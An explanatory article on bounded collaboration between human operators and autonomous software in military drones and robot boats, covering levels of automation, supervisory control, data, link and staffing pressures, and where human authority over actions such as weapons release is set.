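# Bounded Collaboration between Humans and Intelligent Autonomy in Unmanned Systems

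## What bounded collaboration means

Bounded collaboration is a design goal for drones, robot boats and other vehicles with nobody on board. The goal is for people and capable software to share the work of a mission, with the software acting only within limits that people set and can change. The phrase is not an established term and has no agreed definition. The engineers and armed forces who pursue this goal mostly use other terms for it, such as human-autonomy teaming or mixed initiative.

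Older unmanned vehicles needed at least one operator each, and often several. *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026) describes an uncrewed-vessel industry beginning to move from one operator per vessel to one operator overseeing several. A person in charge of several vehicles cannot steer them all, so software has to do more of the work, and someone has to decide what it may do without human approval.

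### One operator, four vehicles

Suppose a navy is looking for a small boat that may have laid mines near a busy strait. Most of the other boats in the area belong to fishermen. One operator, working from a laptop on a ship, has four vehicles: a drone helicopter, a fixed-wing drone, a robot boat and an armed drone. The mission is invented, but *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, accepted for publication in 2011) gave each participant in a simulated search the same fleet. The study's planning software can serve as the software aboard.

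An *unmanned system* consists of the vehicles, the laptop, the data links and the operator, though only the vehicles are unmanned. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) even say in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, written for a NATO task group, that there are "no truly uninhabited systems", because operators will always be involved in some way.

In *automation*, a machine carries out a task by following a preset procedure, as the fixed-wing drone does when it holds its height and flies from one waypoint to the next. In *autonomy*, the machine chooses among actions to reach a goal as circumstances change, without outside intervention. For example, the robot boat might take over the drone helicopter's patch of sea when the helicopter runs low on fuel, without an order from the laptop. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) quotes the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the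 US Secretary of Defense, as saying that a system whose rules permit no deviation is automated, not autonomous.

In practice the line is less clear. In the system that Cummings and colleagues built, each vehicle calculates how much a task would add to the score of its own plan and sends that number to the others as a bid. The highest bidder gets the task. The software can plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second. Every step of the auction follows a fixed rule, but the outcome depends on where the vehicles are and what they have found so far, so nobody could have specified the robot boat's actions in advance. Whether the designers fixed the action itself or only the way of choosing it is therefore a more useful test than whether the system follows rules.

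The operator in this search does not steer anything. The operator marks an area on the map that needs a closer look, the software works out which vehicle should go and by what route, and the map shows the result. This is *supervisory control*: a person intermittently gives goals to a computer that runs the vehicle, and receives feedback from it. How closely the person supervises can differ from task to task within one mission:

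- The operator is *in the loop* where the software must wait for a person. The armed drone can shadow a hostile boat, but it cannot fire until the operator has confirmed what the boat is and approved the shot.
- The operator is *on the loop* where the software goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. The vehicles choose their own search patterns, and an operator who dislikes the pattern can add a search task that forces the software to replan.
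- The operator is *out of the loop* where the software acts without a person. It schedules refuelling by itself, to spare the operator the work.

Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" in a negative sense. Draper and colleagues describe operators who nominally supervise the automation but rely on it so heavily that their skills fade and any abnormal situation overloads them.

### Intelligent autonomy

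The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) sorts systems into scripted, supervised and intelligent ones. A scripted system, such as a guided weapon, follows a prewritten plan and has no contact with people after launch. In a supervised system, software does some of the planning, sensing and monitoring, while an operator connected by a data link makes the decisions, interprets the sensor data, diagnoses faults and coordinates with other systems. In an intelligent system, software also does those four jobs. *Intelligent autonomy* in this sense means that software plans, interprets what it senses and replans, which once required a person. In the search, the robot boat would be able to tell a wake from a wave, recognize that a blank sonar screen comes from a failed sensor rather than an empty seabed, find another way to finish its task, and inform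 the other vehicles.

Most unmanned vehicles in 2005 were supervised systems, and the Council reported that software able to replan a mission after an unexpected event was still uncommon. It also said that even a highly autonomous vehicle would need people to set its objectives, rules of engagement and operating constraints, help with launch and recovery, and authorise weapons.

The Council's classes show that independence and intelligence are different things. A guided bomb needs no human control after release, yet it is the least flexible machine in the classification. The Council also compared a thermostat, which it rated 100 percent autonomous at a trivial task, with a crewed fighter aircraft, which does very complex work with little autonomy. The real unmanned vehicles of the time fell between these extremes, close to a straight line along which autonomy rose with task difficulty. The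 Council took this to mean that designers were not treating the amount of autonomy as a choice. Bounded collaboration depends on that choice, because it gives very capable software less independence than its abilities would allow.

### Collaboration: what each side lacks

The case for sharing work between people and software is that they reason differently. Software is exact, but only within a formal model of the world, so its accuracy depends on how well that model fits. People decide more broadly and flexibly, but they use mental shortcuts that can mislead them even when they have the right information. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes this difference and treats combining these two kinds of reasoning as the central design problem.

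The search is one example of bounded collaboration. Cummings and colleagues' software plans a vehicle's path by comparing possible routes and picking the one most likely to reveal a new target. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so in the experiment the software looked only four waypoints ahead. Without an operator, it searches nearby areas thoroughly but can neglect a promising inlet on the far side of the map. An operator sees at a glance that the inlet has not been searched, but could not calculate good routes for four moving vehicles in the time available.

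Cummings and colleagues measured how much human operators improved the missions. After about half an hour of training, participants each ran three ten-minute missions. The software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and participants could accept it or ask for changes. For comparison, one person acted as a perfectly obedient operator in 27 missions, accepting every plan and never adding a search task. The participants who worked with the software changed its plans about 30 percent of the time. They found over 20 percent more targets than the obedient operator at every planning interval, and up to 50 percent more. They also covered up to 30 percent more area, but not when new plans came only every 120 seconds. Once a target had been found, people made no measurable difference to tracking it. The software tracked targets between 79 and 99 percent of the time.

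The 50 percent comes from a favourable sample. Only nine of the 31 participants followed the instruction to review the software's plans when prompted. These nine were also the best performers, and the researchers compared only them with the obedient operator. The experiment therefore shows what a willing and able operator can add to a 2011 planner in a short simulation, but it provides little evidence about an average operator. A planner with more computing power might also look further ahead and need less help.

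Autonomous systems can also help people. RoboLeader, a software agent built for research at the Army Research Laboratory, coordinates a team of robots for one person. Hill, Chen and colleagues (2014) report in *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)* that participants who had to surround a moving target with simulated robots did better with RoboLeader than by hand, at every level of autonomy tested, and rated their workload lower.

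### Bounded: limits that people set

US defence advisers have tied autonomy to limits for years. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) defines autonomy as a capability that makes an action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. On this view, the software embodies the limits designers place on the decisions they delegate to it. The report's opening pages use the phrase "bounded autonomous capabilities" and also urge designers to think in terms of collaboration between people and systems instead of treating autonomy as a property of the vehicle alone. The Board's later definition, as quoted by C4ISRNET, describes autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity that may act "within specific boundaries". The nearest established term is probably "bounded autonomy", which Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* (2024) models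 on human "bounded rationality".

Hill and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory summarize the goal on a slide headed "A Vision of the Future". Their list of what an unmanned system should do includes "Acts independently, but…" and "Acts within prescribed bounds". Beside these lines they quote Major General William Hix: "Give me a robot that acts like my bird dog." A bird dog ranges over the field on its own and finds game the hunter would miss, but the hunter picks the field and does the shooting.

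Limits on competence are easily confused with limits on authority. At dusk the robot boat may be unable to tell a minelayer from a trawler, which is a limit on its competence that a better camera might remove. The rule that the armed drone may not fire without approval is a limit on its authority, and it would still apply if the drone had better sensors. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) opens with a drone team that has found its target, planned the route, chosen the drone for the strike and calculated the odds, then stops because a person must make the next decision. The scene comes from a manufacturer and is not evidence that any product behaves this way, but it illustrates a limit on authority, because the drones stop even though they are able to continue.

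The limits on a system's authority should still take its competence into account. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) says people should be able to tell whether a system in use is working "within its envelope of competence". A designer who lets software make decisions outside that envelope has set a poor limit. Some limits are ordinary. Marine Technology News' *Unmanned Forces* (2017) shows Royal Navy operators each monitoring a squad of robots, with planning software that marks active areas and no-go zones on a map.

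### Mixed initiative

The most developed account of how the two halves fit together is the mixed-initiative model of Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*. They compare it with two simpler arrangements. In an *adaptive* system, software takes over functions when something triggers it, such as an overloaded operator, and hands them back when things calm down, on terms the operator agreed to before the mission. In an *adjustable* system, the operator decides during the mission when to switch automation on, perhaps by calling a ready-made "play" as a sports coach would. In a *mixed-initiative* system, the person and the software share decisions in real time, and either can take the initiative. Such a system can include both of the simpler arrangements. Barnes, Chen and Hill compare the software, which remains subordinate to its supervisor, to a soldier under a commander.

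*Bounded Collaboration between Humans and Intelligent Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* uses the term "conundrum of control" for the tension between autonomy, which implies that software controls its own actions, and the expectation that a person has ultimate control. It proposes protocols that set in advance whose decision takes precedence. A robot boat can swerve to avoid a collision without asking the operator. When software detects an object whose importance is unclear, it can leave the judgement to the operator. When a missile is approaching, the operator can override the software until a deadline, after which the defences act automatically.

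In the missile case, humans have less control than "ultimate authority" suggests. Once the deadline has passed, the operator on duty has no say, and the only human control is a rule that someone wrote beforehand. That may well be the right arrangement when seconds count, but it shifts responsibility from the operator to the person who set the limit, whom the operator may never have met.

The operator's authority is more tangible when there is more time. In a 2019 example from Barnes and colleagues, software has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and the task becomes urgent. The operator can tell the software to give more weight to timeliness and let it replan, or suggest sending a drone instead and have the software assess the consequences. Information flows both ways, but only the operator can change the software's goals. In the same report, Barnes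 and colleagues caution against taking the term "teammate" literally. People and software differ in their abilities and roles, so a human team is at best a metaphor for how they work together.

### Remote control and full independence

A designer could avoid all this by having people control every movement. Remote control has a record of success. In June 2026 a US Navy drone boat picked up two Army aviators from the sea near the Strait of Hormuz, in what military officials called their first rescue at sea by drone. An operator piloted the boat remotely, according to AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. The Navy uses such boats for surveillance, and Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the boat's role in the rescue a surprise. A person at the controls could use it for a task it was not necessarily equipped for.

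That example involved only one boat, with a working link. Remotely controlling the four vehicles in the search would take at least four operators, or one operator who leaves three vehicles idle at any moment. Each vehicle would also need a steady connection. According to Draper and colleagues, such connections can have delays that make direct steering impossible, limit the operator to a narrow "keyhole" view through the vehicle's cameras, and break, leaving the operator unable to see or respond. An enemy could also stop the search by jamming the signal. Even with the link intact, people do not always drive better than the vehicle does. In tests that Hill and colleagues summarise, a small ground robot kept closer to its course and finished sooner on its own than under remote control.

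Fully independent vehicles don't rely on a communications link. The navy could launch all four with orders to find the minelayer and deal with it, and jamming would not interrupt the mission. Underwater vehicles already need much of this independence because radio hardly works there. The National Research Council describes a trade-off in which more autonomy requires more onboard sensing and computing but reduces the need for communications and operators.

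Fully independent vehicles would miss more boats in the search. The obedient operator in the study by Cummings and colleagues gives a rough measure of this, because that operator contributed nothing to the plan. At the widest gap, the software's own plans found about two thirds as many targets as the guided ones. A more serious problem is that no one could correct the vehicles' errors. Draper and colleagues call automation "brittle" because its designers fix its decision rules early and cannot foresee every circumstance. Suppose the navy learns an hour after launch that the suspect boat is carrying refugees. An operator with a working link can call off the armed drone at once, while fully independent vehicles would continue with their original orders.

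Bounded collaboration keeps much of the benefit of each alternative, but it needs capable software, a usable link and a cooperative operator. In the experiment, 22 of 31 participants did not consistently work with the software. The limits also have to hold on board when the link fails, so people must set them before the vehicles leave.

### The designer's decisions, in order

The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that designers had often divided work between people and computers implicitly, without examining the consequences for users or costs. If designers divided the work explicitly for the search, they would make roughly the following decisions, each depending on the ones before it.

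1. *What to automate.* Holding a course is an easy case. Recognising a minelayer is a hard one, and the designer needs a reason to hand over either.
2. *How to divide the remaining work.* The answer may change between transit, search and attack, which is one reason the Board distrusted scales that give a whole vehicle a single "level of autonomy".
3. *Where to set the limits.* These cover where each vehicle may go, what it may do there and for how long, and who may change the rules during the mission.
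4. *How many vehicles to give one operator.* Every question the software has to refer to a person takes up some of that person's time, so this number depends on the division of work and on the limits.
5. *What happens when contact is lost.* The robot boat might wait, come home or carry on, and somebody has to answer for what it does in the meantime.
6. *How to test the system.* The tests have to cover the vehicles, the software and the operator together, including situations that nobody planned for.
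7. *How far to rely on it.* An operator who trusts the software too little wastes it, and one who trusts it too much will miss the moment when it mistakes a trawler for a minelayer.

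## Why network-centric operations need automation and autonomy

When designers begin by deciding what to automate, they assume that an armed force has to automate something. The fullest argument for that assumption comes from *network-centric operations*, in which a force gains strength by linking sensors, commanders and weapons so that they share information. Critics doubt how much these links can achieve, but even a modest network can carry more than its users can read, watch or answer.

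### Where the idea came from

The idea reached a wide military audience through Cebrowski and Garstka's *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. According to *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, supporters expect people at every level of command to share one picture of the battle and commanders to act on it sooner. Scattered units could then organise themselves for urgent tasks, or "self-synchronise". In the search for the minelayer, the fixed-wing drone's image of a suspicious boat would reach the ship, the robot boat and an allied patrol aircraft at the same moment, and whichever was closest would go and look.

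Supporters of network-centric operations often cite Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's usefulness grows with the square of the number of its users. The reasoning is that *n* members can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five members have 10 possible connections and fifty have 1,225. The law is a rule of thumb from the communications business and does not measure combat power. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter from the mid-2000s, see a drawback in this growth. Each member of the fifty-member network can receive messages from 49 others instead of four, but has no more attention to give them. They therefore treat automation as a basic component of network-centric operations.

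The theory met resistance early. Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, objected that Cebrowski and Garstka predicted total dominance of the battlefield and supported the prediction with studies of businesses. Cebrowski later directed the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation. In his foreword to the office's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, he found encouraging progress in Afghanistan and Iraq, but he was judging an idea he had promoted. In 2005 the National Research Council applauded FORCEnet, the Navy's version of the concept, but found no concrete plan with adequate money behind it. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, looking back after about a decade, called the promise of a battlefield without the fog of war tempting.

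The case for automation holds despite these criticisms because it rests on a much more modest goal than total dominance. Even a navy that only wants its drones' images to reach the right people in time still has to find enough analysts, other staff, link capacity and time.

### The volume of data

According to the National Research Council, coalition aircraft collected 42,000 battlefield images and 3,200 hours of video during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over the 720 hours the Council counts for the war, that is about one image a minute and an average of more than four video streams running day and night. Watching every stream once would have taken about thirteen people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters can find that many people, but a single ship may not be able to, and interpreting the video takes more work than watching it once.

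While preparing for that war, the aircraft carrier USS *Truman* received imagery by satellite broadcast at 4 megabits per second (Mbps), or about 170 gigabytes over four days. The crew then shut the feed off because the ship's few analysts could not keep up. The Council described this evidence as anecdotal, and one ship's experience can't show how common the problem was, but a faster link would not have helped the *Truman*'s analysts.

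The Council considered two remedies. One was to find more analysts, most cheaply through "reach-back", in which analysts on other ships and on shore share the work over the network. This moves part of the burden from the analysts to the network links. The other was to make each analyst more productive with software that lines up pictures of the same place, detects changes, tracks moving objects and flags likely targets. The Council expected the need for such software to keep growing in the long run, and thought the software of 2005 was already good enough to assist analysts.

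Handling large volumes of data therefore mainly requires automation. Software that flags a possible minelayer among forty trawlers does not have to decide what to do about it. The same is true of *data fusion*, which filters and combines raw information from different sources before anyone sees it. However, fusion can remove detail that people need. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report preliminary results from a 2005 study in which military personnel matched missiles to missions using either detailed tables or a graphical summary backed by a search algorithm. The participants generally found the tables too much work, but felt that the summary left out detail they needed to understand the problem.

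### The capacity of links

In 2005 the US military's standard link for sending imagery down from aircraft, the common data link, ran at 10.71, 137 or 274 Mbps. Only the slowest speed was secure, and the link worked only within a line of sight of about 200 kilometres. Beyond that range, imagery had to go by satellite, and the Navy's leased commercial satellite service gave deployed forces 2.044 Mbps.

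A drone's slowest standard downlink ran at 10.71 Mbps and a leased channel carried 2.044 Mbps, so relaying the downlink at its full rate would have taken 5.2 channels. Four such drones would have needed 21 channels, and a single downlink at the top speed would have needed 134. A drone that sent less data or compressed it better would have needed less capacity, and a smaller version of the link started at 1.5 Mbps, which fits in one channel. Still, the Council heard that some officers refused drone feeds because a feed could saturate their ship's bandwidth.

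Distance caused part of the shortage, because radio signals weaken with the square of distance and the satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up. A relay drone 36 kilometres away is a thousand times closer, so the same signal arrives about a million times stronger. The Council suggested that drones passing data to one another might improve a fleet's communications as much as its surveillance.

Commands need far less bandwidth than imagery. The common data link's uplink ran at 0.2 Mbps, so one leased channel could have carried ten such uplinks. When capacity is short, the vehicle therefore needs onboard automation to sort the imagery before sending it. If the robot boat can pick out the one vessel that matters, it can send a 100-kilobyte still of that vessel over the leased channel in less than half a second.

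A broken link calls for autonomy instead, because compression cannot get an order through it. The Naval Research Advisory Committee's *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012) lists unreliable or contested communications as its first reason for requiring autonomy. In the accompanying slides, the committee observes that autonomy had advanced furthest where communication is poorest, and gives ocean gliders as the example. These slow underwater vehicles collect measurements on long missions with very little human help. Their task is simple and their surroundings are benign, so they have an easier job than a robot boat that loses contact among fishing vessels.

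Some link problems need neither automation nor autonomy. In Iraq, Marines flew a small drone called Dragon Eye, and several times its pictures reached headquarters too late to use, reportedly because units had to switch between incompatible radio systems. Manufacturers had also built four versions of a supposedly common link, and no two manufacturers had shown that their equipment worked together. Common standards and thorough testing would fix these problems more cheaply than intelligent software.

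### The time available

Delays occur both before information reaches the person who needs it and after it arrives. Traditionally, users with an urgent need received data only after analysts had finished with it. To reduce this first delay, the Council preferred to send the data to both groups at once. This shortens the wait but gives commanders raw images, which they need software to sort.

Once operators have the information, the time they have to act on it depends on the situation. In the automatic mode of the US Patriot air-defence system, operators had about 15 seconds to veto a launch. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan judge this too short to identify false radar targets or establish whether an aircraft is friendly. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in under two weeks. Having so little time to respond to an incoming missile is a reason to let a machine act, but it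 also leaves people almost no chance to catch the machine's mistakes.

Few decisions in an unmanned mission must be made within seconds. A vehicle may have only seconds to avoid a collision or evade a missile, but a vessel suspected of laying mines may stay in view for an hour. The need for speed therefore supports autonomy for a narrow set of reactions, but gives little reason to hand over other decisions. In *Autonomy & Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, Stack (2019) of the Office of Naval Research makes a broader case for vehicles that adapt "at machine speed" in unpredictable surroundings. Such vehicles would be useful wherever the enemy also adapts quickly, but the slide states an ambition and gives no measurements of how quickly these decisions must be made.

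### The number of staff

In the mid-2000s, Britain's Royal Air Force flew American-owned Predator drones over Iraq from a base in Nevada. Hoyle reported in *Flight International* that a detachment of 44 people supported a single orbit (one aircraft's continuing presence over an area) for 12 hours a day. The detachment had eight pilots, seven sensor operators and 29 others, including intelligence, weather, operations and administrative staff, some from outside the air force. At the same ratio, the four vehicles in the minelayer search would need 176 people.

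That ratio became a serious problem as demand grew. US orbits over Iraq and Afghanistan rose from 12 in 2007 to 35 in 2009, with a goal of 50 for 2011, according to Airforce Technology (2009). Each orbit ran for 24 hours and needed at least two shifts, and the US Air Force expected to need 800 operators for its larger drones by 2013, up from 350. These plans more than doubled the number of operators but increased the number of orbits by less than half. The targets are for different years, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that each drone would need fewer people as the fleet grew.

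In *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief*, Junker (2011) began a Pentagon research plan with the problem that too few people were available to control constant surveillance, while both the data and the deadlines were moving "beyond human scale". Junker's targets were to halve the command staff for a notional area of 100 square miles by 2016, and to cover 1,000 square miles by 2018 with no increase in supporting staff. The brief does not report any results.

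Staffing is one reason to use both automation and autonomy. Automation can take over routine flying and much of the image sorting. For one person to operate several vehicles, a force also needs autonomy, because vehicles that stop and wait for instructions whenever something unexpected happens would soon be queuing for the same operator. Even with autonomy, one operator can handle only a limited number of vehicles. In one simulation of Tomahawk missiles that needed only high-level supervision, operators performed worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

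### The Navy's Intelligent Autonomy programme

The US Navy had already tried to build software for all of these problems. The Office of Naval Research planned the first contracts of its Intelligent Autonomy programme for 2003. According to the trade journalist John Keller, the office wanted vehicles that could replan after damage or a change in the rules of engagement, evade threats, and work in teams. The software would replan data transmission as well as the route, working out when to transmit and over which link or satellite.

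Steinberg's *NAWCAD S&T Abstract*, a progress summary from about 2006, gives the goal as managing five to ten vehicles of three to five types from one control station. By then, one contractor had demonstrated software in simulation for four underwater vehicles and two aircraft. The University of California, Berkeley had flown four aircraft that shared control among themselves despite limited communications, and the Navy had tested the programme's software with seven operators. The flight test is the most relevant to the link problem. The summary does not give success rates for any of these trials.

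*Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner and colleagues, 2006) reports that experts sometimes questioned the plans their software produced. They struggled to state a mission in the form the software required, or to see why it had chosen a given plan. Better algorithms alone would not remove this difficulty, which the paper traces to differences between the operator's goals and the software's. An operator gives the software an explicit goal, such as identifying the vessels in an area, but also has unstated ones, such as not alerting the enemy. The software has its own built-in goals, such as saving fuel. In the minelayer search, it might save fuel by sending the robot boat along the shortest route, straight past the suspect. That could alert the suspect and make the plan useless to the operator.

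Their remedy was a map that showed the operator which considerations shaped the plan. A red boundary marked where a vehicle risked loss, and a blue one marked where the enemy might detect it. An operator might accept crossing the blue line but not the red, while the software might avoid both equally. Experts who knew the programme's software generally liked the design, but others criticised some of its basic ideas. The evidence consists of comments on a prototype and does not include a test of whether the map improved missions. Still, the programme showed early on that software written to relieve operators gives them the new task of explaining to it what they want.

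### Objections

One objection is that automation moves staff elsewhere without reducing their number. In 2005 the Global Hawk surveillance drone could taxi, take off, fly its mission and land after one keystroke, so its "pilot" mainly handled messages from air traffic control and watched the aircraft's status. But its radar produced so much data that the Council cited it as an example of how analysts could be swamped. The British figures also support this objection, since software that did all the flying and aimed the camera perfectly would have freed at most 15 of the 44 people.

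The Naval Research Advisory Committee accepted much of this objection. Its interviews with commercial users of autonomous systems found that people were still involved in the work but were getting more done, and it warned the Navy that unmanned systems do not necessarily reduce staffing. The answer to the objection is therefore that automation lets each person cover more. A government that approves a programme to cut posts may not get the reduction it expects.

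Sharing more data may also overload the commanders it is meant to help. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan point to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, when operators faced hundreds of alarms in a short time, settled on wrong explanations and ignored evidence against them. A network can overload a headquarters in the same way. More communication does not guarantee understanding. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) cite the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah, where units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings and an American aircraft attacked Marines in the confusion.

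This is a good argument against sending everything to everyone. The Navy was already learning to keep imagery in archives on shore, from which ships could fetch what they needed. But crews still have to find the right picture among thousands, so they depend on automated sorting. They also depend on that sorting being right, because if the software wrongly discards a picture, the commander never sees it and cannot know about the mistake.

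A force could also fly fewer vehicles, which would reduce the data, the staff and the load on the links. This would not help a vehicle that loses its link or has two seconds to avoid a collision, because an operator could not intervene in time in either case, however small the fleet. A smaller fleet would also cover less sea. The Naval Research Advisory Committee expected the contested area of ocean to grow while the number of US ships did not, and saw autonomous systems as the only practical way to add capacity. That conclusion holds only if the Navy must watch the whole area, which is as much a political choice as a technical one.

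Commanders could instead delegate more to their juniors, as armies did long before computers. Madison and colleagues describe how junior commanders in the US Army today repeat the mission and the senior commander's intent in their own words, then explain how they plan to carry it out. This delegation saves time and keeps working when radios fail, and self-synchronisation depends on it. It works less well for unmanned vehicles because they have no junior commander on board. If the nearest person cannot reach the vehicle, commanders can delegate only to its software.

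### What has changed

Sorting has become easier, and the US military's main tool for it is the Maven Smart System, AI software for analysing data and managing battles. Maven has more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). These reports show how widely Maven has been adopted, but give little evidence of whether analysts now keep up.

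Connecting the data is going more slowly. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, examined the Pentagon's effort to link the armed services and their allies (Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control). Operations centres still relied largely on "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read data from several screens and type it into another system. The services were building their own solutions largely in isolation, and overly strict secrecy rules kept them from sharing data. The effort's founding slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that most people now considered this aim unrealistic. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found progress in sharing information with allies, but no clear standard for when the Air Force's connecting architecture would be ready to release.

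Links can now carry more data but have become less dependable. The US Army is equipping command posts with antennas for low-orbit satellites. These satellites are far closer than those of 2005, so connections are faster and have less delay. The antennas are part of both a quick upgrade prompted by the war in Ukraine and its successor, Next Generation Command and Control. The Army hopes to field the new system in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found neither a detailed schedule nor a full estimate of lifetime costs. DefenseScoop reported that the Army is seeking nearly $4 billion from Congress to develop the system further. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army awarded the contract in October 2026 to extend the system, starting with I Corps. The network's communications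 proved resilient in a trial in early 2026, but the testers did not push them to full capacity and left simulated disruption of the links for later events.

The war in Ukraine shows why those later tests matter. Both armies jam the radio links of small drones, and both have responded with drones steered through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. The fibre restores human control, but it limits the drone's range and leaves it trailing a cable. Other drones carry software that can finish an attack after the link drops, with less human control.

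Processing more data on board would also reduce the load on communication links. AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy* describes a 2025 demonstration for the US Joint Staff in which three robot boats analysed their own camera and radar data, identified simulated threat vessels, alerted one another and then moved to intercept as a group. George Galdorisi, who wrote the article, works for a Navy research centre and favours faster adoption, but concedes that one success is not enough to convince sceptics. He gives no detection or error rates.

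The time available for decisions has probably shrunk, though the evidence is mostly expectations. The Pentagon expects its forces to handle more data and act faster than their opponents. In June 2026 it launched an "Agent Network" for battle management, decision support and targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). When one side's software gets faster, the other side has less time to decide. Madison and colleagues warn that commanders could end up merely supervising the output of such systems, without understanding enough to intervene.

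Staffing is the constraint that has eased least. Galdorisi writes that most of the Navy's unmanned platforms still need a controller's constant attention, and that crowded ships often have no room for the people this requires. Meanwhile, planned fleets have grown. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within about two years. In Ukraine, a typical small attack drone has needed its own pilot for the whole flight, so flying a thousand at once would take a thousand pilots, plus the people who analyse the images.

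## Dividing the work between operator and machine

For one person to direct four vehicles, software has to take over most of what four pilots and their crews would do. In the search for the minelayer, that work includes finding boats, identifying them, tracking the suspicious ones, choosing which vehicle goes where, refuelling and, in the worst case, firing. A designer can give each task to the operator, the software or both. Tasks are usually shared, because most have some parts that suit people and others that suit machines.

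### Four parts of a task

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that most tasks divide into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. To identify a boat, for example, an operator or machine photographs it, compares the photograph with known types of vessel, declares the boat hostile, unknown or friendly, and passes that label to the other vehicles. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. Software might take the photograph and shortlist the possible types, while the operator decides.

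Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan apply these stages to network-centric operations. Acquisition means monitoring friendly forces and surveillance systems, analysis means fusing and displaying data, and decision means planning, replanning and allocating resources quickly. They add that four stages may be too coarse, and cite a 2003 proposal by Miller and Parasuraman to divide each stage into sub-tasks. For example, when a photograph of a vessel is analyzed, software can measure the hull instantly, but a person may be better at noticing that nobody on deck is fishing.

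### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for the degree of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. The table below paraphrases the shorter version that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000 and applies it to deciding which vehicle should inspect a boat that has stopped near the strait.

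| Level | What the computer does | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator studies the map and picks a vehicle |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists all four vehicles |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the two that could arrive in time |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends the robot boat |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The robot boat goes when the operator accepts |
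| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The robot boat goes after 30 seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot boat goes and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The operator finds out by opening the boat's task list |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | A message appears only if the software rates the change as important |
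| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The robot boat goes, and the operator has no part in it |

The scale measures different things at different levels. Up to level 4, the person chooses, with increasing help from the computer. Levels 5 and 6 concern who authorises the action. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts before the person can object, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out. Moving from level 6 to level 7 therefore takes far more control from the operator than moving from level 2 to level 3, although each is a single step on the scale.

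### Consent and exception

At level 5, *management by consent*, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only after a person approves. At level 6, *management by exception*, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time, so it goes ahead if the operator does not answer.

Suppose the operator is busy with a false alarm on the far side of the map when the software proposes sending the robot boat to the stopped vessel. Under consent, the boat waits, and the vessel may leave. Under exception, the boat goes, perhaps towards a crew that the navy wanted to watch from a distance. The designer has to judge which mistake would do less harm. Exception is reasonable for inspections, since a needless one usually just wastes some fuel, but firing a missile calls for consent because a needless strike could kill a fishing crew. Exception also assumes that the veto period is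 long enough for the operator to reach a judgement, and the 15 seconds that the Patriot crews had was too short.

A design's labels do not always show which rule applies. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for naval robot boats that adapts an eight-level NASA scale and names each level. At level 4, "task delegation", the software proposes tasks and the person, who is classed as in the loop, selects one. If the person selects nothing within a preset time, however, the software goes ahead with its own proposal. "Human-approved execution", meant for safety-critical actions, also begins when the operator approves or a visible countdown runs out. Starting because the countdown ran out is management by exception. An officer who read "human-approved" in a specification could reasonably believe that nothing would happen while the operator was distracted,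 so a specification should state what the machine does when the operator does not respond.

### Choosing a level for each part

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list the harms of too much and too little automation. With too much, operators lose manual and mental skills and lose track of a situation that the software does not explain. They then need a long time to diagnose a failure and take over. The software may also follow its rules literally in conditions its designers never considered. With too little automation, routine work under time pressure overloads the operator's memory, mental shortcuts distort decisions, and results vary from one attempt to the next.

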